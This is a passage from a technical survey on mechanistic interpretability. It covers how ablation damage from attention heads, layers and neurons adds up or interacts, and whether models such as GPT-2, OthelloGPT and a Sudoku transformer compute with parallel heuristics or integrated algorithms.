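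The task is also unusual. Researchers return to it because Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out the heads' roles by removing whole groups, and those roles make the signs of the interactions interpretable. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that heads may not divide so cleanly into groups in other models and tasks. When several heads share several functions, an interaction between two of them may mix dependence, overlap and opposition.

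## How well single and pairwise effects predict larger ablations

Pruning half of a model's heads removes dozens of components at once, as does ablating everything outside a circuit. The measurements so far give some support to the claim that most pairs of components are nearly additive, since distant layers and most pairs of heads seem to interact little. But it doesn't follow that removing many components together does about as much damage as the sum of the damages from removing each one alone.

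### Small interactions add up

Suppose removing any one of a model's 144 heads alone does damage e, each pair of heads has an interaction of 0.01e, and there are no higher-order terms.

| Heads removed | Sum of single damages | Sum of pair terms | Pair terms as a share of joint damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2e | 0.01e | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10e | 0.45e | 4% |
| 50 | 50e | 12e | 20% |
| 144 | 144e | 103e | 42% |

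Removing all the heads in this model does 247e of damage, but the single damages add up to only 144e. The gap comes from the interactions between pairs, because the number of pairs grows roughly with k², where k is the number of heads removed, while the number of single terms grows in proportion to k. An interaction of 0.5% would be too small to detect in most experiments, so anyone who measured the pairs would call this model additive.

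Interactions accumulate like this only if most have the same sign. If each of the 10,296 pair terms were +0.01e or −0.01e at random, their sum would typically be about 1e, because the total would grow with the square root of the number of pairs. For large removals, the signed average of the interactions therefore matters more than their typical magnitude. In language models, the interactions between nearby non-critical layers are mostly positive, and the interaction share rises as more layers are removed, from 7–21% for two groups to 22–50% for the largest sets.

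Higher-order terms can be even smaller and still have a large total effect. The 144 heads form 487,344 triples, so a three-way term of 0.0001e in each would add another 49e. No experiment could detect a single term that small, so researchers have to remove large sets to find out whether damages add up over them.

### Fitting a sum to random ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, predict the effect of ablating many parts of a model at once with a method called COAR (component attribution via regression). They zero the weights of a random subset of parts, run the model on one example and record its margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any wrong class. After tens of thousands of repetitions, they fit a separate linear model for each example, which gives each part one coefficient and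 predicts the margin from the sum of the coefficients of the remaining parts. They test the predictions on new random subsets.

The parts are much smaller than attention heads. In the image networks they are single convolutional filters, and in the language models they are single rows of weight matrices or groups of ten.

| Model and data | Parts | Share removed | Subsets used in the fit | Correlation on new subsets |
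|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, children's stories | 64,512 | 2.5% | 200,000 | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes/no reading questions | 55,552 | 2.5% | 100,000 | 0.66 |

A correlation of 0.74 means the linear model accounts for 55% of the variance in the margin, and 0.85 means 72%. Some of the remaining variance may come from estimation error rather than interaction, because most of these fits have fewer than five subsets per coefficient. That is less likely for ResNet-18, where cutting the data to a fifth lowered the correlation only from 0.7 to 0.65.

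The metric can also lower the correlation. Shah and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.85 for a one-layer fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10. If that means one hidden layer, each logit is a sum of the neurons' contributions, so the effects of removing neurons on it add exactly. The correlation would then fall below 1 because of estimation error and because the margin can switch to a different wrong class when an ablation changes which one has the highest logit.

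The most relevant comparison for the second claim is between fitted coefficients and the effects of removing each part alone. In ResNet-50, with 5% of the filters removed, the sums of these single effects had a correlation of 0.34 with the measured margins, compared with 0.65 for the fitted coefficients. Single effects explain about 12% of the variance and fitted coefficients 42%. Since both predictions are sums, the gap shows that a filter's effect in the intact network poorly predicts its effect when more than a thousand other filters are missing.

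Even a high correlation would be weak evidence that the predicted total damage is accurate, because correlation doesn't change if every prediction is too low by the same amount or the same factor. The training subsets for a given model also all have the same size, so adding a constant to every coefficient shifts all the predictions equally, and the fit's intercept can absorb the shift. The data therefore determine only how much worse it is to lose one filter than another.

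The predictions were still useful for choosing small sets to remove. Shah and colleagues used the coefficients to select eight of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters. Ablating these eight cut accuracy on the class "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20% and preserved overall accuracy.

### What a fitted coefficient measures

The fitted and single effects differ because a regression coefficient is an average over many damaged networks. Suppose an experimenter removes each component independently with probability q. With enough data, the coefficient for component i is the average extra damage from removing i, given whatever else happens to be missing. In terms of the interaction terms μ defined earlier, this is

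β_i = c({i}) + q Σ I_ij + q² Σ μ({i,j,k}) + …

where the first sum runs over all other components j and the second over all pairs j, k. A pair term counts only when the partner is missing too, which happens with probability q. At q = ½ the coefficient is the Banzhaf value, the single-component counterpart of the Banzhaf interaction index.

In the 144-head example, β is 1.07e when 5% of the heads are missing on average, 1.14e at 10% and 1.72e at 50%. The coefficients include the average interaction, so the linear fit can be excellent. At 50% it explains 99.9% of the variance in damage, even though the single-head damages add up to only 58% of the damage from removing all the heads. This fit is inaccurate outside the range of ablations used to fit it. It predicts a damage of −26e instead of 0 for an intact model, and 221e instead of 247e when all the heads are removed.

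Shah and colleagues saw a similar dependence in ResNet-50 when they fitted one set of coefficients with 5% of the filters removed and another with 10%. The 5% fit predicted small ablations better, and the 10% fit predicted large ones better. If the damage from removing each filter added up, both fits would have recovered the same coefficients, apart from estimation error.

A linear fit can also be good even when particular components interact strongly. The next table shows the correlation that the best linear fit would reach for a model made up of many separate pairs.

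| Type of pair | One removed | Both removed | I_ij | Correlation, 10% missing | Correlation, 50% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps of a chain | 10 | 10 | −10 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Mutual backups | 0 | 10 | +10 | 0.43 | 0.82 |

A linear model predicts the chain's damage almost perfectly when 10% of the components are missing, even though the chain is as far from additive as a pair of helpful components can be. Both members of a pair are rarely missing at once, so the interaction seldom affects the fit. With mutual backups, damage occurs only in those rare cases, so the linear model fits poorly. When half the components are missing, the model reaches a correlation of 0.82 for both kinds of pair, higher than for either of the two ResNets.

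A correlation of 0.7 or 0.8 is therefore compatible with a model that has many chains of dependent steps. It is evidence against the model consisting mostly of pairs of parts that back each other up, at least when the experimenter removes only a small share of the parts.

### Searching for a few important interactions

A linear fit could include a coefficient for every pair, but 96 heads already have 4,560 pairs and 142,880 triples. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that only a few interactions matter and searches for them. It also assumes that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that when three components interact strongly, some of the pairs among them usually do too.

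The method has three main steps.

1. It runs the model on random subsets in which each component has an even chance of being present.
2. It fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones. A tree that first asks whether head A is present and then whether head B is present can represent an interaction between the two.
3. It converts the trees into Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. The coefficient of a set T is the average of the model's score over all subsets, with a plus sign for subsets that keep an even number of T's members and a minus sign for the others.

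The coefficient of a single head, multiplied by −2, is its Banzhaf value, and the coefficient of a pair, multiplied by 4, is the Banzhaf interaction index. These coefficients describe a network with half of its candidate components missing, where interactions can be quite different from those in the intact network. In the earlier example of three mutual backups, all single damages and pairwise interactions are zero, and the three-way term accounts for all 10 points of damage. When each backup is missing half the time, removing one does 2.5 points of damage on average, and each pair has an average interaction of +5. A search of this kind can find backups that a pairwise matrix misses.

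Butler and colleagues tested for a hierarchy in interactions between words and between image patches. They took the strongest interactions and looked at the subsets with one fewer member, and more than 80% of these were also among the strongest. The boosted trees performed poorly in a simulation without this hierarchy, which had ten unrelated five-way interactions.

For attention heads, they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 231 multiple-choice questions on US history. They studied three groups of 96 heads, each containing all the heads in three adjacent layers, at the start, middle and end of the network. For each group, they measured accuracy on 120 of the questions with 5,000 random subsets of heads. They then used the fitted function to choose which heads to keep, and tested the pruned model on the other 111 questions.

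The heads chosen by ProxySPEX gave higher test accuracy than those chosen by a linear fit to the same data, in all three groups of layers and at all three pruning levels. They also beat the best of 5,000 random choices. Butler and colleagues graph the accuracies but don't state the size of the gain over the linear fit. Their headline improvement of about 20% in predicting a model's output is for words and other inputs, not heads. The test has 111 questions, so each answer is worth 0.9 percentage points and a gain of a few points would come from only a few questions. This makes the consistency across groups more persuasive than any single comparison.

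Butler and colleagues also report that interactions account for more of the variation in accuracy in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads of the same layer. Their ablation method may create some of these interactions, because it scales up the remaining heads in a layer to compensate for the zeroed ones. If half the heads are zeroed, the outputs of the others are doubled. Removing one head therefore changes the contribution of every remaining head in its layer, whatever the heads compute. The scaling applies at every depth, so it doesn't by itself explain the increase in deeper layers, but an experiment without it would give a cleaner estimate of the interactions.

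The 5,000 runs took about two and a half hours on one GPU. A complete pairwise matrix for 96 heads needs nearly as many runs (4,657), so the choice between them depends on whether someone wants to know how the intact model works or which half of its heads to keep.

### A surrogate for whole layers

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, apply a similar approach to whole layers, treating each as a player in a cooperative game. For a 32-layer model, they measure the perplexity of 8,000 pruned versions that keep 30, 27, 24, 21 or 18 layers. They then train a small neural network with 64 hidden units to predict the ratio of the intact model's perplexity to the pruned model's. This surrogate can represent interactions, and it is so fast that they use it to score another 80,000 combinations. From these they estimate each layer's average contribution, and they remove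 the layers that contribute least.

In Llama-2-7B, the surrogate explained about 94% of the variance on new combinations of the same sizes. Part of that must come from the number of layers removed, since removing 14 layers nearly always harms the model more than removing two. Fitting a linear model to the same combinations would show how much the interactions add.

The surrogate's accuracy also depends on the model sizes in its training data. It was trained only on versions that kept at least 18 layers, and it explained only 25% of the variance on versions that kept 21, 18, 16, 14 or 12 layers. Some of the drop in accuracy may reflect a narrower range of scores, because heavily pruned models all score poorly.

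The combinations used for the averages also matter. When Ding and colleagues drew combinations fully at random instead of fixing how many layers to keep, the method chose worse layers to remove. With 12 layers removed from Llama-2-7B, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 116, compared with 38 when the number of layers kept was fixed. Averages over networks that barely work seem unreliable even for choosing which layers to prune.

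With the fixed sizes, the method reached a perplexity of 38, compared with 58 for a greedy search that removes one layer at a time and re-measures the rest. The 38 was somewhat lucky, since runs with 3,000 to 15,000 combinations gave 44 to 55. In Llama-3-8B, the greedy search did better than the method on Wikipedia text after 12 removals (127 against 305) but worse on web text (90 against 66).

The last step of the method discards much of what the surrogate has learned by reducing each layer to one average. These averages can't represent that two layers are safe to remove separately but not together. The chosen sets are also nested, although the best six layers to remove need not include the best three. For Llama-2-7B, the set of six includes all three layers from the smaller set (21, 23 and 11).

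Ding and colleagues give a small example of how choosing layers by their individual damage can lead to the wrong pair. Removing layers 27, 10 and 11 one at a time gave perplexities of 14.98, 14.99 and 15.02. Removing the two least important, 27 and 10, gave 15.45, but removing 10 and 11 gave 15.43. The interaction of layers 10 and 27 is therefore 0.06 higher than that of layers 10 and 11, an exception to the usual pattern of stronger positive interactions between neighbours. The difference is tiny and comes from ten short text samples, so the example is mainly an illustration.

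### All interactions with a removed set

Fitting a function to thousands of subsets is unnecessary if the question concerns one particular set, such as the name movers in GPT-2 small. For a removed set S and another head u, the conditional co-ablation of Gong and colleagues, described earlier, rests on the change in u's effect:

Δ_u(S) = [c(S ∪ {u}) − c(S)] − c({u})

In terms of the interaction terms, this is

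Δ_u(S) = Σ μ(R ∪ {u}), summed over all non-empty subsets R of S

The proof writes the joint damage c(S ∪ {u}) as the sum of the terms μ for all subsets of S ∪ {u}, and c(S) as the sum for all subsets of S. Subtracting c(S) from c(S ∪ {u}) leaves the terms for sets that contain u. One of these is the single damage c({u}), and subtracting it too leaves the sum of all interactions, of any order, between u and heads in S. With three name movers in S, this sum has seven terms for each head u: three pairs, three triples and one set of four. With ten removed heads, it would have 1,023.

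For the three name movers and the 141 other heads, the full sum takes 283 runs besides the intact one. Measuring all the pairs between the two groups takes 567 and omits higher-order interactions. The pairwise version ranked a published backup head above another head 92.7% of the time, compared with 94.1% for the full sum. In this circuit, the higher orders add little to the ranking, and the main advantage of the full sum is that it needs half as many runs. The difference grows as more heads are removed. With ten removed, the full sum would need 269 runs and the pairwise version 1,484.

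Gong and colleagues rank heads by the growth in the squared size of their effect, which gives higher scores to heads whose effects are already large. An effect that doubles from 1 to 2 scores 3, while one that doubles from 3 to 6 scores 27. Dividing the two squared sizes instead of subtracting them raised the success rate to 98.4% and put all eight published backups in the top 20, though the ratio becomes unstable for heads with almost no effect in the intact model. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate the effects, takes much less compute. Applied once before and once after removing the name movers, it reached 91.1% with two forward and two backward passes. It requires a known task measure, such as the margin between two names, whereas the ablation method uses the whole prediction.

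The identity also explains why a greedy search succeeded where the pairwise formula of Su and colleagues failed. At each step, the greedy search measures the extra damage, which includes interactions of every order with the layers already removed.

A pairwise matrix is still necessary when nobody knows which set to remove first. The conditional measurement starts from a chosen set and doesn't show which of its members a head interacts with. It can also be applied step by step. If an experimenter removes components 1 to k in turn,

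c({1,…,k}) = Σ c({i}) + Σ Δ_i({1,…,i−1})

so the changes in effect add up to the whole gap between the joint damage and the sum of the single damages. This takes one run per component, besides the single ablations, and shows where additivity breaks down. In the model with 144 equal heads, the first head removed costs e, the second 1.01e and the last 2.43e. In a real model, the size of each step depends on the order of removal, but the total gap does not.

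## What additivity and interaction blocks imply about heuristics and integrated computation

Two inferences from an interaction matrix to how a model computes both skip a step. Near-additive damage is taken as evidence of separate heuristics, and blocks of interacting components are taken as evidence of integrated computation.

### From additivity to heuristics

The argument for heuristics runs as follows.

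1. If a network consists of separate heuristics, the damages from removing its components add up.
2. In trained networks, the damages nearly add up.
3. So trained networks consist of separate heuristics.

The conclusion follows only if nothing except separate heuristics makes ablation damage additive. This unstated premise is the weakest part of the argument, but the two stated premises also have problems.

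The first premise holds if every heuristic writes directly to the logits and the experimenter measures damage in logits. If the experimenter measures accuracy instead, the effects of ablation needn't add up, even in a model that is a bag of heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues sorted the important arithmetic neurons of Llama3-8B into types, such as neurons that respond to an even first number, and zeroed one type at a time. Accuracy on the prompts to which a type applied fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. It didn't fall further partly because other types of neuron still raised the correct answer's logit. Heuristics that raise the same answer's logit therefore look like partial backups for one another when the experimenter measures accuracy.

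The second premise is true of some removals only, since neighbouring layers interact clearly and small interactions accumulate when many components go at once.

### Programs compiled into transformers

Testing the unstated premise requires networks that certainly aren't bags of heuristics. The compiler Tracr turns a short program into transformer weights, so researchers know exactly which algorithm the network runs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 compiled programs from InterpBench, a collection for testing interpretability methods. In 99 of them, the interaction between a component and the routes around it was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching the component changed the output.

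Tracr gives every variable a separate set of directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of all the others, and an operation takes in only the variables that it uses. So an interaction can arise only when an operation combines the component's output with something else that differs between the two inputs, for example when it compares two counts.

This measure, called INT earlier, pairs a component with the routes around it, whereas an entry in an ablation matrix pairs two components. Take a program in which A counts something and B turns the count into an answer. Score the output 1 if it matches the clean prompt and 0 if it matches the corrupted one. B reads only A's count, so the score depends on A and not on the routes around it:

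INT = (both clean) + (both corrupted) − (only A clean) − (only A corrupted) = 1 + 0 − 1 − 0 = 0

If we now ablate A, B and both, using outputs from the corrupted prompt, each of the three ablations loses the whole point, so I_AB = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The same two-step program therefore has the largest possible negative interaction by this measure and no interaction by the other.

The measures also disagree in GPT-2 small. The backup head L10H10 has an INT of −0.37 logits but an interaction of only −0.015 with the three name movers. The two values for L11H2 are +0.002 and +0.596. The effects of restoring and ablating a circuit can differ just as much. Khemais applied both operations to five circuits and found differences of 0.22 to 0.85, where 1 is full recovery of the answer.

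The compiled programs show that a component's effect can be independent of its surroundings without the component being a separate heuristic. They don't show that an explicit program can have an additive ablation matrix, and many of them probably don't have one.

### Exact methods that run in parallel

A better counterexample comes from a reader's comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report by Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues on a model that plays the board game Othello. The comment describes a standard circuit that adds numbers in a fixed number of steps, however long the numbers are. Instead of passing a carry from column to column, the circuit checks every way in which a carry could arise, all at once. A carry enters the hundreds column if

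- the tens digits sum to 10 or more, or
- the tens digits sum to exactly 9 and the units digits sum to 10 or more.

Each check reads only the original digits, and neither uses the other's result. With random digits, the tens digits sum to 10 or more in 45% of additions, the other condition holds in 4.5%, and the two never hold together. If a separate component performs each check, removing one makes the hundreds digit wrong in 45% of additions, removing the other in 4.5%, and removing both in 49.5%. The interaction is exactly zero, even when measured in accuracy, although the two checks together are a complete and correct method for finding the carry.

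"Ensemble of heuristics" therefore combines two claims. The first is that the components work in parallel instead of using each other's results. The second is that their rules are rough and local and don't amount to a general method. Additivity is evidence only for the first. The comment suggests judging the second by whether a short description generates the whole list of rules. If one does, the list counts as an algorithm.

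Training can produce additive parts of this kind. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. One circle is imprecise, because the answers next to the correct one also score highly, so the network uses several circles that turn at different speeds and adds their scores. In its simplest form, the score of answer c for the sum a + b is

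Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), summed over the speeds k

where p is the number at which counting starts again. Take p = 7 and speeds 1, 2 and 3. The correct answer's lead over the next number up is 0.38 from the first circle, 1.22 from the second and 1.90 from the third. Removing any two circles costs exactly the sum of the two single losses. Within each circle, though, the network has to multiply functions of a by functions of b, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. An ablation matrix of whole circles would be additive and would miss this multiplication entirely.

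### The Sudoku transformer

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles. It solves 97.5% of new grids. To find out how it represents the board, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from the residual stream. In the middle layers, probes identified which digits each row, column and box already contained with perfect accuracy, while probes for the digit in each cell were only 80% accurate. The model organises the board by row, column and box, the groups to which the rules of Sudoku apply.

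The model also uses this representation. Kniazev and Fijalkow took the placement the model was about to make and overwrote the residual stream to mark that digit as already present in the cell's row, column and box. When they did this at the most sensitive layer, the placement's logit fell by about 25, and the model nearly always switched to another move.

Many attention heads in the middle layers concentrate on one row, column or box, or on a group of three. They lower the logits of digits already present there and raise those of absent digits. Kniazev and Fijalkow mean-ablated three such heads and measured the change in the logits of illegal placements.

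| Head | Region it covers | Change in its own region | Change in a similar region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Layer 5, head 8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | Box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Each head applies the rules mostly in its own region, which suggests that the heads' effects add. A digit already used in both the row and the box would then have its logit lowered twice. This prediction is untested, because Kniazev and Fijalkow removed the heads only one at a time. Several heads can also cover the same region.

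Strong interactions are also likely elsewhere in the model. The last MLP contains 91 neurons that each respond when exactly one digit remains possible in a particular cell, and each raises the logits of all nine digits in that cell about equally. This commits the model to that cell, where the earlier layers have nearly always ranked the correct digit first already. Ablating the neurons for a cell lowers the correct placement's logit by 11.4.

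Suppose a cell's row excludes 1, 2 and 3, its column excludes 4 and 6, and its box excludes 7, 8 and 9, so only 5 remains. If removing either the row's head or the column's head silences the neuron, then removing one or both lowers the logit for 5 by 11.4 through the neuron. This contributes −11.4 to the interaction. If the experimenter instead measures the margin between 5 and another digit in the same cell, the neuron's contribution cancels and the heads may look additive.

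Sudoku is a useful case because eliminating candidates, which is plausibly additive, contributes to a structured model of the board, and a later step depends on the combined result. But the evidence comes from a single small network trained on one kind of puzzle.

### From blocks to integrated computation

Strong interactions between components don't establish that the components depend on each other, because an interaction has several possible causes, which differ with its sign. The opposing argument relies on this inference when it moves from strong interactions within a block to dependence between the block's components, and from that dependence to the conclusion that the model runs an integrated computation.

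A positive block indicates redundancy, as with the name movers and their backups. Voting heuristics also produce one, even when none uses another's output. Suppose three such rules each add 1 logit to the correct answer and a rival answer starts 1.5 logits ahead. Removing one rule leaves the model's answer correct, but removing any two makes it wrong, so all three pairs have an interaction of +1 in accuracy.

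A negative block can come from serial steps or from saturation. For example, removing any one, two or three steps of a three-step chain does the same damage, say 1. The same is true of three unrelated components that each break the model completely when removed. In both cases, every pairwise term is −1 and the three-way term is +1, so even the full list of interaction terms can't distinguish them.

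Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, analyse a third case with the same pattern. The output is 1 if an odd number of three binary inputs are 1, so predicting it requires all three. They prove that some well-known indices, including Faith-Shap, give every pair of inputs an interaction of zero, although the computation is entirely joint. An ablation matrix does detect an interaction, because it starts from the intact system. Removing one or more inputs raises the squared error by ½, so every pair has an interaction of −½, but a chain or saturation would also produce this pattern.

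They propose recording two numbers for each pair, the largest synergy and the largest redundancy over all backgrounds of other components. Their synergy corresponds to a negative I_ij. If a pair is a chain in one background and a backup in another, the two numbers record both effects, which could cancel in a single signed score. They applied the method to ten heads in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small and report that it separates redundant backup heads from synergistic pairs.

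Researchers also read the same negative sign in opposite ways. Earlier work on the model studied in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) ablated 20 pairs of internal features from the same biological pathways, and every joint effect was smaller than the sum of the individual effects. The paper interprets this as redundancy, whereas in the IOI circuit smaller-than-additive damage marks serial dependence. The features' effects could also simply overlap. If each of two features affects ten later features and five of these are shared, removing both affects only fifteen.

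Blocks along the diagonal of a layer matrix may only reflect a band, in which interaction declines steadily with the distance between layers. Suppose two layers at distance d have an interaction of e^(−d/3), close to the decay that Su and colleagues measured in Gemma. If 12 layers are divided into three consecutive groups of four, the mean interaction is 0.59 within groups and 0.23 between them, a ratio of 2.6, even though the matrix contains no groups. Dividing the layers at other points would also produce apparent blocks.

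### How to test a block

A block should be compared with random sets from the same depths whose members, when ablated alone, do as much damage as the block's members do.

1. Choose the block without using the matrix that will test it, for example from the weights or from a separate half of the prompts.
2. Compute the mean interaction within the block, minus the mean interaction between its members and all other heads. Keep the signs.
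3. Replace every member with a random head from the same layer that does similar damage when removed alone, and compute the same difference for the new set. Repeat this many times.
4. Count the substitute sets that score at least as high as the block, or at least as low if the block is negative. With k such sets among N, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1).

Keeping the layers fixed in the shuffles prevents a depth band from being mistaken for a block. Keeping the damage from single ablations similar helps separate a block from the effects of saturation and from the tendency of large removals to interact more. Once the full matrix has been measured, the shuffles need no further model runs. If the researcher found the block by searching the matrix, they must run the same search on every shuffled version.

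Good matches can be scarce. The three name movers are in layers 9, 9 and 10 of GPT-2 small, which has 12 heads per layer, so only 66 × 12 = 792 sets of three heads have the same depths. Vaidyanathan and colleagues find that removing one of the three, L9H6, improves the margin by 0.47 logits. Only two other heads improve it more when removed, and both are in later layers, so L9H6 has no close match in its own layer. The experimenter must then either accept heads from neighbouring layers, or predict each pair's interaction from its distance and the damage from removing each head alone, and look for blocks in the residuals.

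Whole layers need a different test because there is only one layer at each depth. A simple test is to slide the group boundaries along the diagonal. In the 12-layer band above, any other four consecutive layers have the same mean interaction, 0.59, so this test gives no reason to prefer the original groups.

Existing controls cover parts of this. Gong and colleagues compared the name movers and backups with a random set of the same size, and Wang matched random sets to a community's layers but not to the damage from ablating each head alone. Wang also tested how well the weights of head pairs line up, using randomly rotated versions as a baseline. Between 70% and 89% of pairs differed clearly from the baseline, some more strongly coupled and others less. When most pairs in a trained network differ from chance, a comparison with chance is too easy to pass and doesn't single out a block.

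A block that passes could reflect either a chain or saturation. To tell which, the experimenter can check whether removing an earlier member changes a later member's output. Kim and Lim's connected component measures this change for layers.

### What the studies of arithmetic measured

Nikankin and colleagues found evidence for heuristics by examining individual neurons in four language models, so the case for heuristics doesn't rest on interaction matrices. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. The researchers could assign 91% of these neurons to a recognisable type of rule. Removing neurons whose rules applied to a given prompt hurt accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply.

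The model's mistakes are also consistent with a weighted vote among heuristics. Prompts it answered wrongly had more applicable heuristic neurons on average than prompts it answered correctly, but those neurons added slightly less in total to the correct answer's logit.

Nikankin and colleagues didn't measure interactions. They removed whole groups of neurons but didn't compare the joint damage with the sum of the individual damages, so their knockouts only indirectly support the hypothesis that the rules are independent. They also warn that Llama3-8B reads every number up to 1,000 as a single token, while the methods people use depend on separate digits. A model that reads digits one at a time might work differently.

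Later studies found more structure. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) collects evidence on both sides, including heads that pass on carries in 7-billion-parameter models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that general-purpose language models use a version of the clock method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama-3.1-8B handles hours, days and months by adding in base 10 and then converting the sum to the right cycle. For six months after August, it would compute 8 + 6 = 14 and convert 14 to 2, February. The paper traces the addition to 28 neurons, which write periodic features of the sum.

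Nikankin and colleagues studied a closely related Llama model, so the two descriptions may be partly about the same thing, even though they seem to conflict. A neuron that responds whenever the answer ends in 4 looks like a heuristic when studied alone, and like one digit of a base-10 calculation when studied with its neighbours. Nikankin and colleagues consider periodic features only one part of a wider mechanism. An additive matrix for these neurons would be compatible with both accounts.

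*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that one step uses another's result. In one prompt, a conference runs from January 13 to March 13, which is as long as the time from May 13 to a date the model must complete. The model has to infer the two-month gap and then add it to May. Arora and colleagues varied all three months and split the activation at the last token into parts that depend on one month, on two months jointly and on all three.

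In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the part that depends jointly on the first two months hurt accuracy most around layers 15 to 17. From about layer 18, the part that depends on all three months mattered instead. Removing the two-month part at layer 15 also prevented the three-month part from forming later.

These interactions are between input words, not components, so they aren't entries in an ablation matrix. Structure alone is weak evidence, because the parts for the other two pairs of months were also neatly organised, but removing them barely changed accuracy.

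### What the Othello studies measured

OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer that predicts legal moves from the list of moves so far. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The model first computes the board state and then uses it to predict legal moves, so the computation is serial at this scale. Lin and colleagues found many local rules within each stage. They also found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that detect about three quarters of the 1,036 board patterns that can make a move legal.

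Removing a pattern neuron from layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average. Removing one from the last layer raised the probability by 15%, so the pattern neurons there suppress moves. Lin and colleagues also describe an early rule that sometimes assigns discs to the wrong player, a mistake that later layers correct. They think the model probably uses a bag of independent heuristics, but they can't rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm.

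The rules probably do not act independently if some of them correct others. Removing a faulty rule and its correction together might do less harm than removing only the correction. Lin and colleagues ablated the pattern neurons one at a time, so they did not measure this.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, extended the work with small decision trees, which described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. They suspect that the remaining neurons take part in more distributed computations. For each square, they zeroed all the neurons that respond to one pattern that makes a move there legal. The move's logit fell by 1.61 on average when that pattern was present, and by 0.72 when a different pattern made the same move legal, so the rules for a square evidently overlap. Again, they didn't compare the effect of removing a group with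 the summed effects of removing its neurons one at a time.

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found that OthelloGPT's representation of the board is more structured than earlier probes had shown. Those probes used a separate direction for each combination of square and colour. Lee and colleagues recovered these directions from one set of vectors for squares, another for colours and a matrix that binds the two. Directions that look separate can therefore come from a shared structure.

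The architecture may also push the model towards local rules. Another comment on Lin and colleagues' report points out that a transformer can't start from its finished representation of the board after move 20 when it processes move 21, because that representation is complete only in a late layer, and early layers at the next position can't read it. The simplest procedure, updating the board once per move, takes up to 60 sequential steps, but the model has only eight layers. On this view, many parallel rules could be close to the best solution available.

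### What each picture predicts

The next table compares rough rules that work side by side with a general method whose steps use each other's results.

| Observation | Ensemble of heuristics | Integrated computation | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of pairwise terms | Near zero in logits, positive in accuracy where rules overlap | Negative between helpful steps, positive between backups | Only on negative terms, once saturation is ruled out |
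| Higher-order terms | Small in logits, large in accuracy when many votes cross one threshold | Large, with signs that alternate along a chain | Somewhat in logits, hardly in accuracy |
| Dependence on the input | Terms change with the surface patterns that activate the rules | Terms appear whenever the problem needs the step | Yes |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Accuracy falls where no rule applies | Accuracy and interactions persist | Yes, unless the rules are a complete list |

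The usual matrix, averaged over familiar prompts, mainly tests the first row, where the pictures agree most. The third row suggests a better experiment. For addition problems, a researcher could compute the interaction between a component that detects a carry and one that uses it, separately for each prompt. If the model uses a carrying procedure, the interaction should be negative for every sum with a carry, whatever the digits, and zero for all other sums. If it uses a collection of rules about number ranges and last digits, the interaction should vary with those ranges and digits instead.

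Unfamiliar inputs can reveal differences between models that look equally good on ordinary tests. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, report that OthelloGPT, which trained on random legal games, assigns little total probability to illegal moves, though this rises to 7.1% near the end of a game. They contrast it with a model that Vafa and colleagues studied earlier, which trained on championship games. That model produced mostly invalid games after the researchers replaced even a small share of the moves with other legal ones. It also treated the same board differently depending on the moves that had led to it. Both models played Othello, so the training data can determine whether heuristics or integrated computation better describes a model.

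### The best replies

Every negative interaction in the IOI circuit is compatible with the view that models rely on heuristics, because one rule can feed another, as the indirect heuristics in arithmetic do. The circuit's chain of steps carries out a rule of thumb, which is to find the name that occurs twice and answer with the other one. Separate rules can also carry out an exact method, as the parallel carry checks do. The lack of extra depth on harder problems and the resilience that Veit and colleagues attributed to short paths both fit the view that models use short chains and many parallel rules.

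If heuristics can feed into one another without limit, then adding numbers by hand is also a bag of heuristics, and no ablation experiment could be evidence against the bag-of-heuristics view. To be testable, the view has to limit how many heuristics can be chained together or predict failures on unfamiliar inputs.

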